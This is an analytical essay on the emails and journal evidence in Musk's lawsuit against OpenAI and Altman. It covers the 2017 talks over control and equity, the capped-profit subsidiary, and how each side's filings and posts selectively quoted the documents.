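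Toberoff and Parkkinen quoted Musk's ultimatum but summed up everything before it, including the warning about dictatorship, as "some back and forth". They also changed a phrase, writing that Musk feared "providing free funding to a start-up", which sounds like a complaint that OpenAI itself was turning into a business. Musk had actually written about Brockman and Sutskever using his money while they prepared to leave and start their own company.

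Zilis's reports of September 22 support that reading. In the morning she told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". Musk replied, "Ok". That evening she reported that Altman was "Great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it." She added that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and was taking ten days away to think about whether he wanted to work with them.

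Altman was also less optimistic about donations than Brockman and Sutskever, who thought a serious effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. He saw a definite path only to tens of millions. A donor called Holden had disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if it stopped. This was almost certainly Holden Karnofsky, a charity executive who was on OpenAI's board by 2019. Altman mentioned $100 million, but there was no firm commitment.

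These assurances are the strongest evidence for Musk in the court emails. All three men told him, directly or through Zilis, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, after he had made his support depend on it. But none of them said for how long, and Altman's enthusiasm is weak evidence of a permanent promise. The assurances also came in September, four months after Musk's last regular $5 million payment, so they can explain little of his giving beyond the rent he kept paying.

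### The coin offering and "certain failure"

By January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering, in which an organisation raises money by selling a newly created cryptocurrency. Zilis later described it as something like letting buyers pay for computing power in advance. On January 21 Altman warned Musk that OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the offering and its possible unintended effects. He wanted to ask the whole staff for their views in confidence, and Musk replied, "Absolutely."

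Ten days later Musk turned against the coin offering. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, had sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the leading universities. Within the hour, Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He added that he had considered the offering and would not support it, because it would lead to "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

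Toberoff and Parkkinen called the offering "scam-worthy" and said that Altman proposed it and Musk "shot down" the idea. Musk did reject it, for a good reason, but only after considering it. The emails do not show who suggested it first.

The rest of the message is more favorable to Musk. He saw two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. He wrote that the first would need "a major increase in funds donated" and more credible board members. So in January 2018 he still thought of OpenAI as funded by donations. He also threatened to cut his involvement to "near zero" and publicly reduce his association with OpenAI unless they fixed things. Hours later he forwarded Karpathy's proposal to make Tesla the laboratory's cash cow.

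In a reply that OpenAI released, Brockman said they should "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also told Musk that Altman was working on a way to raise money without a public offering, and that people had a "very large appetite" for investing rather than donating.

### What Musk heard in 2018 and 2019

On March 25, 2018, Zilis told Musk that OpenAI had dropped the coin offering. Altman was now considering letting four or five large companies invest, with their return "capped at 50x" if OpenAI built an AGI that made money. He wanted to discuss the plan with Musk in more detail.

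In the same email she reminded Musk that he was still technically a director and needed to send Altman one line resigning as of February 20. His lawyers give the date as February 21.

She wrote again on April 23 to say that Altman had confirmed he planned to sell equity with a fixed maximum return. He would use a "rather unique subsidiary structure" that he wanted to explain to Musk. He hoped to close a first round in four to six weeks, probably mostly with Reid Hoffman's money. Musk had approved the draft Charter three weeks earlier.

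Toberoff and Parkkinen cited these two emails under the heading "Defendants Do Secretly What They Failed to Do Openly". But Zilis had sent both emails to Musk, so Altman was not hiding this plan from him.

The founders registered the new partnership in Delaware on September 19, 2018, as SummerSafe, L.P. On March 6, 2019, Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of the partnership, now called OpenAI LP, and asked for edits. He wrote in his covering note that they had already created the capped-profit company and raised its first round, and that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". He also mentioned talks about a further investment of several billion dollars, on which he wanted Musk's advice.

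The draft set out the capped-profit terms, including the nonprofit's control and the cap of 100 times for the first investors.

The archive contains no reply to that email. On March 11, after the announcement, Musk forwarded Altman a Bloomberg story about it and asked him to "be explicit" that Musk had no financial stake in the new company. Altman answered, "on it". Musk raised no objection to the company in his message, though he may have written it "with evident displeasure", as his lawyers say.

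### When Musk knew of the for-profit

Musk's lawyers filed these messages to prove a broken promise, but the messages supported OpenAI's argument that he had sued too late. He lost on that ground in 2026. He said he had discovered the wrong only in 2022, by which time he had known for more than three years that OpenAI had a for-profit arm.

But someone could know about the for-profit arm without knowing that anyone had broken a trust. Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments did not trouble him because returns were capped, The Mendocino Voice reported. He had argued much the same in his 2024 complaint, where he conceded that there is "little concern" in using a for-profit to raise funds for a nonprofit and called the issue "one of degree". Altman's draft gives this some support, because someone who read that the nonprofit kept control and that investors should never expect a profit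 could reasonably conclude that the charity was still in charge.

Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him, Musk said that whether a capped company was acceptable "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" cap it was really a for-profit. But Zilis had given him a figure of 50 times in 2018, and Altman's draft gave 100 times in 2019, so he knew the number in time to object if the height of the cap was what mattered to him. His explanation also weakens his reading of "non-profit structure" in September 2017, because if he could accept a capped-profit arm, he had not understood the phrase to rule out every kind of for-profit.

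Savitt focused on another document, a term sheet for the new company that Altman had sent Musk. "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," Musk testified (The Star, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit*, 2026). The sheet was apparently four pages long (The Verge, *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet*, 2026). Savitt also asked Musk to identify any message from 2018 or 2019 in which he objected to the plan. The Star dates the sheet to August 31, 2017, but The Verge and The Mendocino Voice put it in 2018. The later year is almost certainly right, because the founders were still arguing about Musk's shares in August 2017.

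The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn't kneecapping OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised an email from Altman about a draft, apparently of the March 2019 announcement. According to Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, Musk also said that Altman had reassured him about the nonprofit after OpenAI licensed its language model exclusively to Microsoft in 2020. The jurors answered only questions about dates, so we can't tell which of these messages persuaded them.

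### The reception in November 2024

Press accounts of "Honest Thoughts" tended to lead with the fight between Musk and Altman. *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI*, a December Associated Press story carried by ABC News, opened with their rivalry and covered the founders' doubts about Altman further down.

On LessWrong, where many readers work on or worry about AI safety, the doubts about Altman drew as much attention as the warning about Musk. One commenter noted that Sutskever and Brockman had criticised Musk and Altman about equally, and thought later events had justified their concern about Altman's desire for power. Sutskever had sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, though Altman returned within days. The same commenter was troubled that Altman had responded to a legitimate question about his motives by calling Sutskever and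 Brockman childish and asking for ten days to decide whether he could trust *them*. That is a fair reaction to the summary, but Zilis wrote it for Musk. Another reader wondered why Brockman had later stayed with Altman when Sutskever had not.

Others blamed the whole group. One reader argued that its members had feared Google would win a race to AGI, and had responded by joining the race and making it faster. Someone else asked what the alternative was, if staying out would have left AGI to people who cared less about the consequences.

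One commenter doubted that the emails contained the important conversations, since "power talk happens on the phone for paper trail reasons". Another thought this overstated, because the founders had discussed AI's dangers at length and Altman had blogged about them. Two of the messages give the suspicion some support. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising, but said of that and OpenAI's hardware plans that he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". When Zilis described the capped-return subsidiary to Musk in April 2018, she told him that he was tentatively due to speak to Altman about it that Tuesday. No message in the archive shows whether that call took place or what they said.

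## OpenAI's December 2024 post and Musk's terms for control

The court emails covered the collapse of the 2017 talks but contained little about what Musk had asked for. OpenAI (2024) published those details on December 13 in a post titled "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". On the same day, its lawyers filed their opposition to Musk's request to block the restructuring. *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit* (Berg, 2024) quotes them calling the request "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor".

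OpenAI arranged the post as a timeline, with a few lines of commentary above each document. The commentary usually describes the documents fairly, but it leaves out some phrases that favour Musk.

### "A standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit"

On November 20, 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit attached to Y Combinator. Musk replied that the structure didn't "seem optimal" and that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". In its commentary, OpenAI replaced the text between these two remarks with an ellipsis. Musk wrote in the omitted text that paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", so he was at least partly objecting to the pay scheme.

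Musk also soon accepted the nonprofit structure. Eighteen days later he drafted the launch announcement, which described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" and included the line "we believe the goal and the structure are right." The November email is good evidence that Musk never objected to for-profit companies in principle, but weak evidence that he wanted OpenAI to be one.

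### The case for more computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in two messages that OpenAI published in full.

In a June 12 update, Sutskever wrote that a big cluster had once let researchers run more experiments but could not make a single large experiment run faster, so a university lab could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run an experiment 100 times bigger without taking much longer. He thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, so the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. Musk answered that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

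Sutskever's July 12 memo, "The business of building AGI", argued that the speed of the available hardware limits what AI researchers can discover, much as physicists can't make up for a small particle accelerator by being clever. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their work and cannot improve the model if training takes longer, and use a bigger model if it takes less time. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years.

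He wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and get exclusive access to Cerebras's chips. Hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially, but he believed OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware".

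In the memo, Sutskever made a good case for raising a lot of money but did not propose a for-profit. The first year's chips would have cost less than the $20 million a year Musk had agreed to donate, though OpenAI also had salaries to pay. The case for bringing in investors depended on Sutskever's forecast of costs in later years. Some of his forecasts were poor, such as his claim that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. But he was right that costs would soon exceed donations, and Microsoft alone had invested more than $10 billion by 2023.

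### From talk of structure to a registered company

Brockman met Musk the day after the memo and texted Zilis about it that evening. He wrote that a discussion of merging with Cerebras had "turned into talking about structure". Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. This account is second-hand, but it was prompt, and Brockman had no obvious reason to misreport Musk to Musk's own liaison. Brockman also mentioned in the text that Musk was about to ask someone for a donation, so Musk had not given up on charitable funding.

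On July 21 Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a research and hardware for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". OpenAI mentions only the for-profit in its commentary. The government project makes the plan look much less settled and less like an ordinary start-up's.

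On August 11 OpenAI's software beat a top professional at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," Musk wrote that night. "This is the triggering event." He did not specify the step, but given the July messages he almost certainly meant the for-profit. The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over it.

On September 15 Jared Birchall, acting on Musk's instructions, registered a Delaware public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which resembles SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation. The registration is the strongest new evidence in the post because it shows that Musk had set up a for-profit, not just talked about one. It does not show how the company would have related to the existing nonprofit. Michigan Public (2026) reported that at the 2026 trial Musk's lawyer Steven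 Molo compared the planned for-profit to a museum store that supports a museum.

### Equity and the chief executive's job

The evidence for Musk's equity demand is a September 4 text that describes him as "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes the text to Zilis, while habryka attributes it to Brockman in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI is probably right, because the same writer mentioned "your overrule provision" earlier in the exchange, and Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a way to overrule Musk. This suggests that Zilis was writing to Brockman. If so, the text is slightly better evidence, since she worked for Musk.

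OpenAI published no message in which Musk asked to be chief executive. But Sutskever and Brockman wrote in "Honest Thoughts", their September 20 letter to him, that he had demanded the position, and he did not dispute this in his reply.

The two sides explain Musk's demand for equity differently. OpenAI wrote that Musk told the others on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman gave a similar account under oath, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk thought his stake should reflect his position as OpenAI's largest funder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman testified that Musk brought a lot of money and "brand value", but that the proposed split undervalued the work of Brockman and Sutskever.

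### The board arithmetic

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever at 12:40 AM on September 13. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, initially Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Investors in the first funding round, in which Musk would hold most of the shares, would appoint "four (not three)". The fourth seat would have given Musk four of the seven votes, whereas three seats each would have left neither side with a majority.

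Musk did not expect to fill his seats immediately, but wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's commentary quotes the first part of this sentence and omits "but this will change quickly".

Musk wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or probably 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". The new seats would go to other investors, allies and independent directors. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove a director.

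| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

If the board added one director, the other directors could tie Musk's four appointees, and if it added two, they could outvote them. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level". He added that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had asked to join the board was truly against them.

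But any two directors could have blocked a new appointment. If two of Musk's four had refused every candidate, the board would have stayed at seven and he would have kept his majority indefinitely. The founders could have blocked candidates too, but that would have preserved the majority they were worried about. The rule protected them from removal, since Musk's appointees would have needed the votes of two founders to remove the third.

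The equity could have helped Musk as well. In the September 4 texts, Zilis and Brockman discussed whether the company would eventually move to a "traditional board", which usually means one that the shareholders elect. Someone with 50 to 60 percent of the voting shares could then choose most or all of the board. New investment would have reduced Musk's stake. If he held 55 percent and the company sold new shares that made up a fifth of the new total, he would have 44 percent. But the board normally decides when to sell shares, and Musk would have controlled the board at the start.

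Sutskever and Brockman were right that the structure gave Musk a path to lasting control. It set no date for his majority to end and did not oblige his appointees to accept new directors. "Absolute control" is too strong, because he could not have removed the founders by himself, and new investors would probably have insisted on seats. The email also does not show that he planned to stop the board from growing. The details about 12 and 16 directors suggest that he expected to give up his majority, but the founders would have had to trust him to do it.

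In the December post, OpenAI wrote that Musk had demanded "absolute control". OpenAI (2025) was more careful in its counterclaims, writing that he wanted sole control "at least in the short term".

### What the founders said at trial

A contract setting an end date for Musk's control could have removed most of the problem. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign anything to that effect, Bloomberg Government reported. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Altman said, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. "My belief is he wanted to have long-term control," Altman told the court (Quartz, 2026).

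Altman was a defendant, and none of the published messages from 2017 shows Musk refusing such a contract. Altman's account does fit Zilis's August 28 email, which passed on the demand for an "ironclad" limit of two or three years. Musk replied that he'd had enough. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified that at a meeting that month, Musk became so angry about the founders' objections that he stormed around the table, and Brockman thought Musk might hit him.

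Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, and that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", according to Bloomberg. He suspected they wanted as much of the equity as possible for themselves. The emails partly support his account. He ended his September 13 message by saying he had "a really good feeling about this", and a week later Sutskever wrote that he and Brockman had been about to make their final commitment.

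### Who ended the talks

OpenAI wrote in the December post, "We rejected Elon's terms." In their letter, Sutskever and Brockman objected to the structure, but they also asked for a meeting that day and offered to give up equity to keep working with Musk. Musk ended the discussions and withdrew his offer. "Rejected" fairly describes their view of the terms, but it makes the letter sound more final than it was.

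OpenAI's commentary on Musk's reply quotes "Discussions are over" but omits his instruction to "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" or go elsewhere, which appears in the full email below the commentary. The omitted instruction is the part that helps Musk. Fortune (2025) later cited the same email as apparent evidence that he disliked the idea of OpenAI abandoning its original structure.

The post also gives the same time, 2:17 PM, for all three replies to the letter, although Altman replied the next morning. This was probably a copying mistake, but it makes Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit look immediate when he had had a night to think about it.

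OpenAI's commentary also omits part of Brockman's email of January 31, 2018. It quotes his call for "a major expansion of OpenAI" but not his advice, later in the email, to try to remain a nonprofit. He gave a moral reason, that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". Four months after the talks collapsed, OpenAI's chief technology officer was still telling Musk that staying a nonprofit was the aim.

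### The reception in December 2024

NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk wanted for-profit structure in 2017* adopted OpenAI's conclusion in its headline, while Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It* (2024) attributed it to the company. Axios' *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk's lawsuit in court filing* (2024) said OpenAI had presented the new emails "without full context" and called that day's court filing "the latest salvo" in the fight. The Star's *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024) reported that one of Musk's lawyers did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

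OpenAI wrote the post for the public, since the court filing also included a number of the founders' emails and already put its argument before the judge. Parts of the post have little to do with 2017. OpenAI told Musk that "You can't sue your way to AGI", and ended by noting that he had founded xAI and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman* that Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, saw the lawsuit as partly performative for both men. Brunson thought Musk was trying to humiliate Altman publicly and that Altman now had a chance to do the same to Musk.

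Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave OpenAI's argument some weight. When she refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, she noted evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit, Law360 reported. But she called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, a question that Musk's wishes in 2017 could not settle.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal journal in pretrial discovery and quoted short passages from it in a court filing. The part covering the six weeks of negotiations ran to about a hundred typed pages. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) set several of the quoted passages beside longer extracts. Both sides had omitted or explained away something important.

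According to the filing, Musk insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The words come from notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". His lawyers left out the part about leaving the nonprofit form, which reverses the impression the quotation gives.

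OpenAI's commentary on the call is not reliable either. OpenAI credits Sutskever, "not Elon", with the idea that the for-profit should be tied to the mission. But Musk had called the new company an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" before Sutskever spoke, and had said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. OpenAI also wrote that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", but he had said only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". Nobody on the call said the nonprofit would control the new company, as OpenAI's nonprofit now does.

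The journal entry for November 6, 2017 is harder to interpret. Musk had stopped his regular donations by then. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified that in return for restarting them, Musk wanted the other three to stay for two years, promise not to recruit colleagues if they left, and give him two more seats on the nonprofit's board. They never agreed to these terms.

Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp". The longer extract shows more hesitation. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with a nonprofit, and Altman wanted to keep Musk involved. Brockman also wrote that it was "not super clear how we get there".

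The lawyers then quoted Brockman writing that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they were doing a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". Brockman was trying to avoid telling a lie, although the quote reads like a confession in the filing. In the journal he goes on to draft something he could honestly tell Musk, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI's argument that "committed" meant accepting Musk's conditions is less convincing, because starting a B-corp would turn a promise about OpenAI's structure into a lie, whatever they had agreed about board seats.

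Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of not being honest with him about wanting to go ahead with the for-profit, "just without him". The filing left out those last three words. The omission matters because Musk already knew that the others had wanted a for-profit with him, but they might have been hiding a plan to go ahead without him. OpenAI says that nobody lied to Musk and that he and his staff knew what the others preferred, but it does not explain why Brockman wrote "correctly".

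Near the end of the extract, Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it to a B-corp without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". He was judging a step that OpenAI had not taken. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary after Musk had left and after telling him about it, and the nonprofit kept control. This was quite different from the conversion Brockman described, but similar enough to make the entry embarrassing.

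When Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, she quoted another passage, from September 2017, that OpenAI's January post did not address. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote, and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg called the notes the most damaging single piece of evidence that Musk had been misled. The passage shows that Brockman was thinking about his own fortune, which he and Sutskever partly admitted to Musk in "Honest Thoughts", but it does not show what he promised Musk.

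Brockman testified that the journal was a "stream of thought" in which he sometimes contradicted himself. That is a good reason not to treat any one line as his settled view, including those OpenAI prefers. The journal also makes his January 2018 email to Musk look less candid. In the email, he told Musk that OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, but less than three months earlier he had written in the journal that he and Sutskever truly wanted the B-corp. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been willing to try an option he liked less.

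In *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, Swift (2026) expected the journal to be a major problem for the defendants in court. Brunson doubted that it could prove fraud unless someone had explicitly promised Musk that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary. Brockman denied under oath that he had made such a promise, and by then Musk had dropped his fraud claims.
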